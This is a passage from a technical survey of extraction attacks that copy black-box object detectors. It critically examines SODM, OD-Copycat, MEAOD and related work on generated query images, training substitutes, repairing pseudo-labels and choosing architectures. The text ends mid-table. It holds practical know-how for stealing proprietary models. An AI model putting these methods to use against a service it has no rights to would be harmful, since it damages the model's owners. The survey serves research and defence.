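$$\min_{S}\max_{G}\;\mathbb E_{z}\big[\mathcal L\big(V(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\big].$$

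The generator therefore keeps moving toward images on which the substitute still fails to match the victim, and the substitute trains on those images.

To adjust the generator, the attacker has to know how the difference would change if each pixel changed. The attacker can't compute this directly because the victim's parameters are secret. Truong and colleagues estimate it instead. They change the image $x$ very slightly in a random direction, query the victim again and check whether the difference grew or shrank. With $m$ random directions $u_i$ and a small step $\epsilon$, the estimate is, up to a constant factor,

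$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\mathcal L(x+\epsilon u_i)-\mathcal L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i .$$

Each estimate takes $m+1$ queries per image, and the generator needs many estimates because it starts out producing noise. This largely explains why the attack took 2 million queries on SVHN and 20 million on CIFAR-10.

For boxes, the loss could measure the distance between the victim's coordinates and the substitute's. Suppose the victim puts the left edge of a box at pixel 100 and the substitute puts it at pixel 120, a difference of 20. If a small change to the image moves the victim's edge to 98 and leaves the substitute's at 120, the difference grows to 22, so the generator should keep changing the image in that direction.

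This only works while the victim returns a box. If the victim returns an empty list both before and after the change, the attacker learns nothing about how the victim's output depends on the pixels. The generator may also settle on images in which the substitute finds an object and the victim finds none. These count as large disagreements, but they only train the substitute to detect less. A service that rounds coordinates to whole pixels would also hide small movements of the box. Images with several objects bring back the problem of matching boxes, which images with one object avoid because the output can be a fixed set of four coordinates.

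*Data-Free Model Extraction Attacks in the Context of Object Detection* claims to present the first black-box attack that extends this technique to predicting box coordinates, and credits its success partly to a new generator setup. Its abstract reports "significant results" from "reasonable queries" but gives no figures. Truong and colleagues call both 2 million and 20 million queries "reasonable", so the word gives little idea of how many queries the attack needs.

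### SODM: pictures from Stable Diffusion

SODM generates its images with Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model already trained to make realistic images. This diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps, guided by the text. Zhang and colleagues chose it over GANs, which are complicated to train and, in their view, produce worse and less varied images.

The attacker first has to find out what the victim can detect, so they send it images of various objects from the internet and note each category it returns with high confidence. ChatGPT then writes prompts for these categories, and Stable Diffusion generates images from the prompts.

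Next, the attacker makes two altered versions of the pictures. The first uses random erasing to cover part of the picture. If that part is important, such as a dog's head, the victim's output may change, which gives the attacker information about the victim's decision boundary. For the second, the attacker computes an adversarial example against Mask R-CNN, a public detector, expecting it to also disrupt the victim's output.

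Zhang and colleagues think that non-maximum suppression makes adversarial examples useful for extraction. If altering the image eliminates the victim's most confident candidate box, a slightly worse candidate nearby may replace it in the output, showing the attacker a box that would normally be discarded.

The victim annotates all three sets, and the attacker trains the substitute on whichever combination works best. An optional last step removes redundant images.

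For the experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a victim with the one-stage architecture RetinaNet on 5,717 images from the 2012 edition of VOC. On 5,823 test images it had an mAP50 of 0.769 and an mAP50:95 of 0.537. These are the results for substitutes with the same architecture:

| Training images | Queries listed | mAP50 | mAP50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 9,633 | 0.664 | 0.430 |
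| Erased | 9,460 | 0.720 | 0.480 |
| Adversarial | 9,155 | 0.727 | 0.483 |
| Original and erased | 14,295 | 0.720 | 0.481 |
| Original and adversarial | 13,964 | 0.728 | 0.483 |
| Erased and adversarial | 8,993 | 0.727 | 0.481 |
| All three | 18,626 | 0.722 | 0.481 |

A substitute trained on the unaltered images alone reached 86% of the victim's mAP50, and the adversarial versions raised this to about 95%. The largest set had twice as many images as the adversarial one, but its substitute scored slightly lower.

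The benefit of altering the pictures is less certain than this table suggests. Adversarial versions raised mAP50 only from 0.705 to 0.717 with Faster R-CNN as the substitute, and from 0.557 to 0.577 with SSD. mAP50 rose for all three architectures, so the effect may well be real, but RetinaNet's gain of 0.063 looks exceptional. Zhang and colleagues give one figure per setting, so an unlucky training run on the original pictures could explain part of that gain.

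It is also unclear whether the improvement came from the victim's answers to the altered images. Random erasing is an ordinary training technique, and a developer can apply it after annotation by covering part of an image and keeping the original boxes. An attacker could do the same without extra queries, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### How many queries SODM takes

The set that combines erased and adversarial pictures has 8,993 entries, fewer than either set alone, so it must leave some pictures out. The set of originals and erased pictures has 14,295 entries, and subtracting the 9,633 originals leaves 4,662 erased pictures. The set of originals and adversarial pictures has 13,964, which leaves 4,331 adversarial ones. These two remainders add up to 8,993, and adding the originals gives 18,626, the size listed for the set of all three. The combined sets therefore seem to include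 every original but only about half of each altered set. Zhang and colleagues don't mention this.

The column labeled "queries" apparently counts training images. It lists 5,717 queries for the victim itself, which is the size of the victim's training set. The erased set has 173 fewer images than the original set it comes from, and the adversarial set has 478 fewer. The missing images may be ones in which the victim found nothing, in which case the attacker sent more queries than the table lists. The count also seems to leave out the web images used to find the categories.

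An attacker who follows the published algorithm would need at least 9,633 + 9,460 + 9,155 = 28,248 queries, because the victim annotates all three complete sets before the attacker chooses among the combinations. The figure of 8,993 is realistic only for an attacker who already knows which combination to use.

To choose the best combination, the attacker also needs a way to score the substitutes. Zhang and colleagues mention no validation images, only the 5,823 test images, so they probably chose by test score. This usually inflates a result, but the effect here is small. Their comparison with other attacks uses Faster R-CNN and the set of 8,993, which gives an mAP50 of 0.716. For that architecture, the seven combinations range from 0.702 to 0.722 and average 0.712.

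A real attacker would have a harder time choosing a combination, because without photographs they would have no annotated test set. They could hold back some generated pictures and compare the substitute's boxes with the victim's, but the combination that does best on generated pictures might not do best on real ones.

### Removing similar pictures

SODM's optional last step looks for redundancy with mutual information, a measure of how much one image's pixel values reveal about another's:

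$$MI(X,Y)=\sum_{x}\sum_{y}P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of pixels in image $X$ that have the value $x$, $P(y)$ is the same for image $Y$, and $P(x,y)$ is the share of positions where $X$ has the value $x$ and $Y$ has the value $y$. Suppose two identical four-pixel images both read black, black, white, white. The pairs black-black and white-white each occur at half the positions, so with logarithms to base 2 the mutual information is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1. If the second image is shifted by one pixel, so that it reads black, white, white, black, all four possible pairs occur equally often, every logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0, and the mutual information is 0.

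Photographs are much smoother than this, so shifting one by a pixel would leave most of the mutual information intact. But the measure still depends on what lies at the same position in both images. Two pictures with the same kind of dog in different corners may score as unrelated, although a detector would learn much the same from both.

Filtering reduced the set from 8,993 images to 8,390 (6.7%), and mAP50 fell from 0.716 to 0.689. Zhang and colleagues present this as a cost reduction that keeps relative mAP at 90%, but it seems a poor trade. Doubling the number of images barely changed the results, so removing 603 redundant ones should have barely lowered mAP50. Either the filter removed useful images or scores vary by a few hundredths from run to run. Removing 603 images at random for comparison would help to tell which. As written, the algorithm also filters after the victim has annotated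 everything, so it saves no queries. The attacker could easily filter earlier, since the calculation uses only pixels.

### SODM against its competitors

Zhang and colleagues compared SODM with two earlier attacks on the same victim, with Faster R-CNN as the substitute:

| Attack | Source of images | Queries listed | mAP50 | Relative mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | Public dataset | 35,780 | 0.207 | 27% |
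| Imitated Detectors | 25% public dataset | 12,000 | 0.612 | 80% |
| SODM | Synthetic | 8,993 | 0.716 | 93% |
| SODM with filtering | Synthetic | 8,390 | 0.689 | 90% |

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz found in *Knockoff Nets* that random images from a different distribution than the victim's training data were good enough to copy a classifier. Their attack did far worse against this detector.

SODM's mAP50 is 0.104 higher than that of Imitated Detectors, but altering the pictures accounts for only 0.011 of that lead. A Faster R-CNN trained on the original Stable Diffusion pictures already had an mAP50 of 0.705. SODM's advantage may therefore come largely from a better image generator. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which generator they used when they ran Imitated Detectors, so the older attack might do about as well with Stable Diffusion.

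The substitute matched the victim on small objects, with an mAP of 0.203 for both, but fell behind on medium-sized objects (0.364 against 0.395) and further behind on large ones (0.468 against 0.598). This is a little surprising, because a prompt for a dog tends to produce a large dog in the middle of the picture, which might leave the substitute weakest on small objects. But the victim itself does poorly on small objects, so the substitute had a lower score to match.

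### OD-Copycat: letting the victim filter the pictures

Leao (2026) developed OD-Copycat in a dissertation at the Federal University of Espírito Santo in Brazil. Leao hypothesizes that the success of an extraction depends mainly on the quality of the images. If the attacker can synthesize the visual patterns that matter for the victim's task, hard labels should be enough, even with few or no real images.

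OD-Copycat uses only images generated by diffusion models, and the victim's outputs guide both the generation and the filtering. Leao reports that the substitute recovered over 83% of the victim's performance. The dissertation's summary doesn't specify whether "performance" means mAP50 or a stricter measure, a choice that made a clear difference for SODM.

Keeping only the pictures in which the victim detects the requested object addresses the problem of empty answers. A text-to-image model sometimes ignores part of the prompt or draws an object that the victim doesn't recognize, and such a picture would teach the substitute that the object is background. But the attacker has to send each picture to the victim to find out whether to keep it, so rejected pictures use up queries too. If the victim recognized the requested object in half of the pictures, a training set of 10,000 would take 20,000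 queries. OD-Copycat, like SODM, could therefore need many more queries than there are pictures in its final training set.

The same dissertation describes Few-Shot Copycat, an attack on classifiers that blends a few images from the victim's domain into a large set of unrelated ones. With ten images from the domain, the substitutes' average performance relative to the victim rose from 85.5% to 92.8%, and one image per category was enough to beat the baselines. Leao also found that the attack needed at least six times less data. A few real photographs would probably help against a detector too, though the result doesn't automatically carry over, because a classifier, unlike a detector, labels every unrelated image.

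### What "no real data" leaves out

Text-to-image models are trained on enormous numbers of captioned photographs, most of them from the web. When an attacker prompts Stable Diffusion for a bus on a wet street, the generated image draws on other people's photographs of buses and streets. An attacker with no photographs can therefore use the model as a compressed, searchable substitute for a very large collection.

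"Data-free" meant something quite different in earlier work on classifiers. The generator used by Truong and colleagues starts untrained and learns only from the attack. It needed 20 million queries for tiny images in ten categories, while SODM's largest set has fewer than 19,000 images. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but Stable Diffusion's prior training probably accounts for much of the gap.

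To copy a classifier, Hondru and Ionescu (2023), in *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*, generate images with Stable Diffusion or another diffusion model, GLIDE, using prompts that contain only a stock phrase such as "An image of a" and a category name. The attacker then has a likely label for each picture before querying the victim, because a picture made from the word "dog" usually shows a dog. Hondru and Ionescu query the victim on a limited number of pictures and estimate the labels of the rest from similar ones. A prompt is less helpful for copying a detector, because it gives the likely category of the main object but no box, and it doesn't cover whatever else the generator put in the background.

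SODM also relies on real images outside the generator. It searches for categories using photographs from the internet, and it produces the adversarial examples with Mask R-CNN, an already trained detector. The standard public version of Mask R-CNN learned from COCO's human annotations, which also cover VOC's categories, so an attacker who has it can already detect dogs, cars and bottles without copying the victim. The attacker could even use it to annotate the Stable Diffusion images and train a detector on them without any queries. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well that would work.

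The substitute may also have learned from real photographs through its initial weights. Zhang and colleagues write that they pre-trained the victim on COCO, but they don't specify the substitute's initial weights. Their algorithm trains it for only 15 passes over the data, which would be very few for a network that starts from random weights. If the substitute also started from COCO weights, it had already been trained on real photographs of all 20 categories before it was trained on any synthetic images.

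Relying on a text-to-image model doesn't make the attack less of a threat to the owner of an everyday-object detector, since anyone can download such a model. The reliance matters more for specialized detectors. Truong and colleagues point out that the most valuable models are often those for which suitable images are hardest to find. A text-to-image model's training images include many dogs but perhaps very few hairline cracks in turbine blades, so it may generate cracks that look convincing to a layperson but that the victim misses. The search for categories could also fail if the web has no pictures that the victim recognizes. Zhang and colleagues tested SODM only on VOC's everyday categories, where Stable Diffusion works best. To copy a turbine inspector's detector, the attacker might need real photographs of cracked blades, most of which probably belong to the companies that make or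 inspect the turbines.

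## Training the substitute on the victim's answers

The attacker now has a folder of images, either photographs or generated pictures, and the boxes and categories that the victim returned for each one. Training a substitute on this folder is mostly ordinary detector training. Zhang and colleagues save the victim's answers in the file format of the VOC dataset, so that standard software can read them as if people had drawn the boxes.

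### One training step

Suppose the attacker sends a photograph of a dog. The victim returns the category "dog", a confidence of 0.9 and a box of 100 by 100 pixels centered at (150, 150). The attacker stores the category and the box as a pseudo-label. During training, the substitute predicts a box of 110 by 90 pixels centered at (158, 146) for the same photograph, with an objectness of 0.6 and a probability of 0.7 for "dog". The training software computes the loss, a single number that measures the difference between the prediction and the pseudo-label, and adjusts the substitute's parameters slightly to lower it. It repeats this process for the other images and goes through the whole folder many times.

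Banitalebi-Dehkordi (2021), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection*, writes out the loss for a YOLO detector that learns from another detector's boxes. It has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{conf}} + L_{\text{class}}$$

The box term is the sum of the squared errors in the center coordinates, width and height. For the dog, it is 8² + 4² + 10² + 10² = 280. Real detectors rescale the coordinates first so that this term isn't much larger than the others. The confidence term is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, and would fall to 0 if the objectness rose to 1. The category term is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36. Where the victim returned no box, only the confidence term applies, and it pushes the objectness toward 0.

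Other architectures arrange these terms differently. RetinaNet has no separate objectness score, and Faster R-CNN computes one set of errors for its proposed regions and another for its final boxes. The attacker can leave the loss unchanged, because the formula is the same whether a person or the victim produced the box. The ordinary loss does not use the victim's confidence score, so "dog, 0.55" counts as much as "dog, 0.99" unless the attacker filters the answers beforehand.

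The attacker doesn't need the victim's training settings either. The victim was trained on batches of four images, but all of Zhang and colleagues' substitutes came closer to it when trained on batches of eight than on batches of four. The researchers had expected a substitute to do best with the same settings as the victim.

### Why ordinary distillation is out of reach

Developers often use knowledge distillation to train a small detector (the student) to imitate a larger one they own (the teacher). This resembles extraction, except that the developers can look inside the teacher.

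Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Object Detectors with Fine-grained Feature Imitation*, make use of that access. Before a detector produces any boxes, it converts the image into a feature map, a grid of numbers that describes each part of the image. Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss $L_{gt}$ for every difference between the two feature maps near an object:

$$L = L_{gt} + \frac{\lambda}{2N_p}\sum_{i,j,c} I_{ij}\,\big(f(s)_{ijc} - t_{ijc}\big)^2$$

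Here $t_{ijc}$ is the $c$-th value in the teacher's feature map at grid position $(i,j)$, and $s$ is the student's feature map, which a small layer $f$ converts to the teacher's format. $I_{ij}$ is 1 near objects and 0 elsewhere, $N_p$ counts the positions near objects, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A client of a prediction service never sees $t$, so an attacker can't compute the penalty.

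Other methods use the teacher's raw outputs. *Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection via Rank Mimicking and Prediction-Guided Feature Imitation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains the student to rank its candidate boxes as the teacher does. A service removes nearly all of these candidates during non-maximum suppression, so the attacker has no ranking to copy.

An attacker who sees only the victim's final boxes may not lose much. Banitalebi-Dehkordi trained a small YOLO student on only a teacher's final boxes for COCO's 80 categories, and it reached an mAP50 of 0.3435. Adding the teacher's features raised this to 0.3496, and in three similar comparisons the features added between 0.004 and 0.012. The features helped more when the student learned from human annotations, raising mAP50 from 0.3449 to 0.3817. Perhaps the teacher's boxes already contain much of what a student can learn from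 its features.

Category probabilities also seem to be less useful for copying a detector than for copying a classifier. Wang and colleagues trained a student on road scenes with a quarter of the teacher's channels. Imitating the teacher's features near objects raised the student's mAP by 6.7 percentage points, while imitating the teacher's softened outputs raised it by only 0.9. They point out that a detector may have only a few categories, so its probabilities contain little information about which categories resemble each other.

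Non-maximum suppression may even help the attacker. Banitalebi-Dehkordi found that distillation from a teacher's boxes works better after this filtering, because the unfiltered candidates of a poorly trained teacher can be too noisy to learn from.

### What the victim's mistakes teach

The attacker has only the ordinary loss to train with, and so depends heavily on the quality of the pseudo-labels. *MEAOD* (Li et al.) describes two main errors in these labels. A redundant annotation marks background as an object, for example a mailbox as a person. A missing annotation occurs when the victim fails to detect an object.

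If the victim labels a mailbox "person", all three terms of the loss train the substitute to predict an object there, classify it as a person and fit a box around it. If the victim misses a cyclist, only the confidence term is affected. Suppose the substitute has already learned enough about cyclists to give this one an objectness of 0.8. The pseudo-labels contain no box at that position, so the confidence term is −ln(1 − 0.8), or about 1.61. With a box it would have been −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Training therefore lowers the objectness even though the substitute detected the cyclist correctly.

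Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Noise Annotation*, also list wrong categories and badly placed boxes among the errors in detection datasets. These two may do more harm. In *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024), researchers corrupted the annotations of a dataset of very small objects. Missing or extra labels lowered the detector's mAP by less than 2 points even at 60% noise, but inaccurate boxes at 30% noise cut it by nearly half. Tiny objects exaggerate the effect, since a shift of a few pixels can move the box completely off the object. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) also cites two earlier studies in which detectors were reasonably robust to dropped labels.

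MEAOD corrects missing and redundant annotations but not badly placed boxes, so it may be correcting the less harmful errors. But researchers who study label noise usually add it at random, and a victim's errors are not random. If someone deletes 30% of the cyclist labels from a dataset at random, the remaining 70% still include cyclists at night, at a distance and behind parked cars. A victim that can't detect cyclists at night will miss nearly all of them, and the substitute will have almost no correct examples to offset the wrong ones.

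Banitalebi-Dehkordi's experiments give some idea of how much a real detector's errors, taken together, lower a student's accuracy. With 80 categories, the student did almost as well on the teacher's boxes (0.3435) as on human annotations (0.3449). With only two categories, person and bicycle, it reached 0.455 on the teacher's boxes and 0.530 on human annotations. Both teachers were about equally accurate, but the two-category student came much closer to its teacher's accuracy. Label errors may matter less when the student is too weak to do better even with correct labels. Most of MEAOD's substitutes have about the same capacity as their victims, which would make them more like the two-category student.

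### Filtering and adding boxes

To reduce redundant annotations, MEAOD discards every box whose confidence falls below a threshold. Each category has its own threshold, which rises with the number of boxes the victim has returned for that category. If the query set contains 20,000 cars and 60 traffic cones, the attacker can discard doubtful car boxes but needs nearly every cone box.

The filter discards some correct boxes, which leaves the objects in them unannotated. The method also requires confidence scores, so it would fail against a service that returns only hard labels.

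To restore missing annotations, the attacker runs the partly trained substitute on the query images at several sizes. Li and colleagues reason that a real object should be detectable whether the image is large or small, while a false detection is more likely to appear at one size and vanish at another. They score each detection $o$ by its scale consistency:

$$C(o)=\min_{1\le i\le n}\;\max_{1\le j\le m_i}\;\text{IoU}\big(o,\,o_i^{\,j}\big)$$

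Here $n$ is the number of image sizes, $m_i$ is the number of boxes the substitute finds at size $i$, and $o_i^{\,j}$ is the $j$-th of these boxes. For each size, the formula takes the largest overlap between $o$ and any of the boxes. It then takes the smallest of these overlaps, so a detection scores high only if some box overlaps it well at every size. If $C(o)$ exceeds a threshold $\theta_u$, the attacker adds the detection to the pseudo-labels.

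Suppose the substitute detects a cyclist and a shadow in a street photograph, neither of which the victim reported. The attacker checks both at half and double size, after converting all boxes to the same coordinates, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Detection | Overlaps at half size | Overlaps at double size | $C(o)$ | Added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 0.70, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Shadow | 0.75 | none | 0 | No |

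The procedure uses no queries because it runs on the attacker's own machine. The substitute can correct the victim's errors on particular images even though it learned from the victim's answers. If the victim finds nine cyclists out of ten, the substitute may learn from those correct examples to find the tenth. The substitute probably won't learn to detect cyclists at night if the victim misses all of them, so it couldn't correct those errors. Repair therefore works best on scattered errors and does little about systematic ones, which are probably more harmful.

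A stable detection can also be wrong. If the substitute labels mailboxes as people at every size, the attacker adds these boxes to the pseudo-labels and trains the substitute further on the error. The formula as printed compares only box positions, although Li and colleagues describe consistent detections as stable in both position and category. An animal that the substitute labels a dog at one size and a cat at another could still count as consistent.

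### What label repair adds

The ablation study in *MEAOD* covers the scale-consistency step, labeled C, but not the confidence threshold. Active learning is A and web images are B. YOLOv5 serves as both victim and substitute:

| Method | COCO mAP50 | COCO mAP50:95 | nuImages mAP50 | nuImages mAP50:95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.428 | 0.247 | 0.529 | 0.317 |
| AC | 0.430 | 0.250 | 0.552 | 0.339 |
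| AB | 0.428 | 0.260 | 0.574 | 0.351 |
| ABC | 0.457 | 0.291 | 0.579 | 0.354 |

With both selection stages in place, repair raised mAP50 from 0.428 to 0.457 on COCO but only from 0.574 to 0.579 on nuImages. Without web images, the pattern reversed, with a gain of 0.002 on COCO and 0.023 on nuImages. No obvious mechanism would make repair depend on web images for one dataset and be nearly redundant with them for the other, so the reversal looks more like variation between training runs. Still, all four differences are positive and average about 0.015, so repair probably helps a little.

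The AC row of the original table wrongly lists an mAP50 of 0.552 on nuImages as 80.5% of the victim's. The victim scored 0.719, so the correct figure is 76.8%. The next row, for the full attack, correctly lists 80.5%. Adding web images after the labels have been repaired raises mAP50 by 0.027, although the identical percentages would imply no gain.

The final detector scored higher with ABC than with AB. Li and colleagues say this verifies that the substitute can update the annotations accurately, but the comparison does not measure the accuracy of the annotations. They could have tested it directly by comparing the added boxes with the human annotations in VOC and BDD100K, which would have shown how many were real objects. The study also does not report results for random selection with repair, so it is unclear how much an attacker could gain from repair without any of MEAOD's selection.

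### More accurate but less like the victim

When the attacker correctly adds an object that the victim missed to the pseudo-labels, they no longer match the victim's output for that object. Suppose the victim detects 60 of 100 objects and a substitute trained on unrepaired labels detects the same 60. If training on the repaired labels lets the substitute detect five more, its recall rises from 0.60 to 0.65, but it now agrees with the victim on 95 objects instead of 100. This helps an attacker who wants to steal a working detector, but not one who wants to use the substitute to learn how the victim behaves.

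Substitutes tend not to learn some of the victim's mistakes, even when nothing is done to correct them. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues measured this for three image classifiers. They queried each victim with 45,000 of its own training images and gave the substitute the same architecture as the victim. The substitutes were right on 95% to 98% of the test images that the victim classified correctly, but repeated the victim's answer on only 21% to 51% of those it got wrong. One substitute was right on 96.67% of all test images, compared with 93.61% for its victim, but agreed with the victim on only 93.50%.

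Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a victim's accuracy limits how closely a copy can match it, because the mistakes are the hard part to learn. Detectors make many more mistakes than these classifiers did, which suggests that agreement would be low. But many of a detector's mistakes are missed objects, which a substitute can easily match by accident. If both models miss a distant, half-hidden cyclist, they agree because neither returns anything there. Neither *MEAOD* nor *SODM* reports agreement, so the effect of label repair on it is unknown.

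### Substitutes with a different architecture

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture has to choose one for the substitute. Li and colleagues tested four mismatched pairs with the same budget of 10,000 queries. Their table lists each pair in the form "YOLOv5/YOLOv7" without explaining the order. The percentages show that the substitute comes first, because that pair's mAP50 of 0.454 is 65.1% of 0.697, the YOLOv7 victim's score. The table below adds the two matched pairs for comparison and gives mAP50 for the full attack, with relative mAP in brackets.

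| Victim | Substitute | COCO | nuImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv5 | 0.457 (71.3%) | 0.579 (80.5%) |
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv7 | 0.435 (67.9%) | 0.543 (75.5%) |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv7 | 0.455 (65.3%) | 0.554 (69.7%) |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv5 | 0.454 (65.1%) | 0.576 (72.5%) |
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | 0.424 (64.9%) | 0.552 (74.4%) |
| Fast R-CNN | YOLOv5 | 0.447 (80.7%) | 0.523 (85.0%) |

Knowing the victim's architecture helped very little. Across the four combinations of YOLOv5 and YOLOv7 as victim and substitute, matched pairs averaged only 0.012 more mAP50 than mismatched pairs on COCO and 0.007 more on nuImages. Against the YOLOv7 victim on nuImages, a YOLOv5 substitute did better than a YOLOv7 one. How well the substitute's architecture learns from 10,000 images seems to matter more than whether it matches the victim's.

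The same substitute score gives a higher relative mAP when the victim is weaker. Fast R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, was the weakest victim, with mAP50 scores of 0.554 and 0.615, and its substitutes had the highest relative mAPs, at 80.7% and 85.0%. These percentages don't show that it was the easiest victim to copy, since its substitute on nuImages had the lowest absolute score in the table.

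MEAOD had a higher mAP50 than both random selection and an adapted version of CloudLeak for every mismatched pair of victim and substitute. Li and colleagues describe the black-box results as over 70%, which is true of all four mismatched pairs on nuImages but only one on COCO. Every substitute in the table is a YOLO model, so the experiment varies the victim's architecture much more than the attacker's.

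Zhang and colleagues tested more varied substitutes on a single RetinaNet victim. All of these used ResNet-50 as the backbone, the part of the network that computes the feature map. These are the best scores for each architecture over seven sets of generated images, again with the percentage of the victim's score in brackets:

| Substitute | mAP50 | mAP50:95 |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.728 (95%) | 0.483 (90%) |
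| Faster R-CNN | 0.722 (94%) | 0.441 (82%) |
| SSD | 0.593 (77%) | 0.367 (68%) |

Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that a substitute does better the more its structure resembles the victim's. That fits the RetinaNet result but not the other two. SSD is a one-stage detector like RetinaNet, yet it did much worse than the two-stage Faster R-CNN. A simpler explanation is that SSD is a weaker detector, particularly on small objects, where its mAP never exceeded 0.059 compared with the victim's 0.203. Training an SSD on human annotations of the same kind of images would show how much of the gap comes from copying rather than from SSD itself, but Zhang and colleagues report no such control.

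The same doubt applies to their test of backbones. When they replaced ResNet-50 with MobileNet-v3-large, all three substitutes fell significantly further behind the victim. MobileNet is from a different family than the victim's backbone, as they note, but it is also a compact network designed for phones and would probably make a less accurate detector whatever it was trained on.

In a similar comparison from legitimate distillation, Banitalebi-Dehkordi trained a YOLO student only on the teacher's boxes. Replacing the YOLO teacher with a Faster R-CNN lowered the student's mAP50 from 0.455 to 0.425 with COCO images and from 0.494 to 0.459 with a larger set, a drop of about 7% in each case. The Faster R-CNN had also been trained on a different dataset, so the change of architecture explains at most part of the drop.

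### A substitute that failed

*Bounding-box Watermarking* (Koda and Morikawa, 2024) reports the worst result for an unsuitable architecture. The paper is about a defense, but the work required training many substitutes. One victim was a YOLOv8s detector trained on CityPersons, a set of city scenes with annotated pedestrians and riders. The attacker had only 450 images to train on. Substitutes using YOLOv8n, a smaller version of the same architecture, reached an average mAP50 of 31.57%, compared with 37.38% for the victim. Faster R-CNN substitutes reached 11.74%.

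Koda and Morikawa had already doubled the Faster R-CNN's training from 100 passes over the data to 200, because 100 were not enough. The defense, which enlarged a few of the boxes that the victim returned, doesn't explain the failure either, since YOLOv8n substitutes trained on boxes altered the same way still averaged 31.31%. Koda and Morikawa conclude that extraction with Faster R-CNN "fundamentally failed" on this dataset.

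The failure may be specific to very small training sets. Faster R-CNN is a much larger network than YOLOv8n, and 450 images with about 2,000 people give it little to learn from. It did well in SODM with about 9,000 images or more. The 2025 conference version of Koda and Morikawa's paper replaces CityPersons with a subset of COCO that gives the attacker 4,447 training images, so the 11.74% appears only in the earlier version.

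### Pretrained weights

Initial weights are another possible explanation. Developers usually start training a detector from weights already trained on a large public dataset, which can make up for a shortage of images. The developer of YOLOv8 distributes it with weights trained on COCO, which contains many images of people. The YOLOv8n substitutes had a large advantage before training on any of the victim's answers if they started from these weights and the Faster R-CNN substitutes did not. Koda and Morikawa don't specify the initial weights for either.

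The classifier experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues show how large this advantage can be. One of their victims was SimpleNet, a small network trained from scratch. With 1,000 queries, a SimpleNet copy also trained from scratch agreed with the victim on 50.39% of test images, while a pretrained ResNet-18 agreed on 81.31% despite its different architecture. With 45,000 queries, the gap nearly closed, at 90.61% for SimpleNet and 91.71% for ResNet-18. The comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture, because every ResNet copy was pretrained and no SimpleNet copy was. Still, it suggests that when an attacker has few queries, good initial weights matter more than matching the victim's architecture.

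Another comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues better separates the effects of architecture and pretraining. They trained SimpleNet copies from scratch on 45,000 generated images. Agreement was 68.35% with the SimpleNet victim and 68.34% with a ResNet-34 victim also trained from scratch, so the difference in architecture had almost no effect. Agreement fell to 51.01% when the ResNet-34 victim was pretrained. They advise attackers to start from pretrained weights if the victim did.

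The advantage grows if the substitute was pretrained partly on the victim's training data, as happened in a study of classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues mention. This could easily happen with detectors too, because the public weights for most architectures were trained on COCO, which is also commonly used to train the victim. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues specify the substitute's initial weights clearly enough to rule this out.

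### Data or architecture

Leao, like Li and colleagues, considers the quality of the query images the most important factor. The evidence supports ranking it above knowledge of the victim's architecture, since substitutes with mismatched architectures did about as well as matched ones in *MEAOD*, and Faster R-CNN came close to RetinaNet in *SODM*.

The substitute's architecture still matters. In *SODM*, switching from RetinaNet to SSD lowered mAP50 by 0.135, while switching among the seven image sets changed it by at most 0.064 for any one architecture. On CityPersons, one substitute did well and another failed on the same images. However, the failure of Knockoff Nets against the same victim suggests that poor data can do even more damage.

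Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that attackers should choose an architecture that suits their data rather than one that resembles the victim. With 1,000 queries, their ResNet-18 copies outperformed the larger ResNet-34 copies against all three victims, but with 45,000 queries the ResNet-34 copies did better. The small YOLOv8n's success with 450 images fits this pattern.

A poor choice of architecture is also much easier to correct than a poor choice of images. The attacker can train several detectors on the same stored answers, compare their boxes with the victim's on images held back from training, and keep the best detector. This takes computing time but no further queries, so keeping the victim's architecture secret gives its owner little protection.

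## Dividing the attacker's images into training and fine-tuning sets

An attacker can also hold some images back from training, annotate them by hand, and use them to train the finished substitute a little further, which is called fine-tuning. Annotating a few hundred photographs costs far less than annotating a full dataset. *Copycat CNN* also fine-tuned some of its classifier copies, but on images that the victim had labeled. Fine-tuning on the victim's labels can make up for unsuitable training images, but it can't correct the victim's mistakes.

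Koda and Morikawa fine-tuned copied detectors on human annotations to see whether this would remove their watermark. They also trained a control detector, which they call the benign model, on the attacker's images with human annotations and without using the victim model. *MEAOD* and *SODM* lack this control.

### Keeping victim, attacker and examiner apart

Koda and Morikawa divide each dataset into three parts that don't overlap: a training set for the victim, a substitute set for the attacker, and a test set for scoring every model. The attacker sends 90% of the substitute set to the victim and trains the substitute on the answers. The other 10% keeps its human annotations and is used for fine-tuning.

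The separation matters because a detector does better on images it has trained on. If the victim had trained on the attacker's images, its predictions would be close to the human annotations, and the pseudo-labels would be better than any the attacker could get for new images. If the victim had trained on the test images, its own score would rise, which would lower the substitute's relative mAP and make the copy look worse than it is. Test images among the attacker's queries would inflate the substitute's score, most of all if they were in the fine-tuning set, where the substitute would learn their correct labels. An overlap between the attacker's two sets wouldn't bias the test, but fine-tuning would then correct the labels of images the substitute had already seen without adding new images.

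The table lists the images in each part, with the number of annotated objects in brackets.

| Part | VOC07 | TrafficSigns | CityPersons | COCO subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
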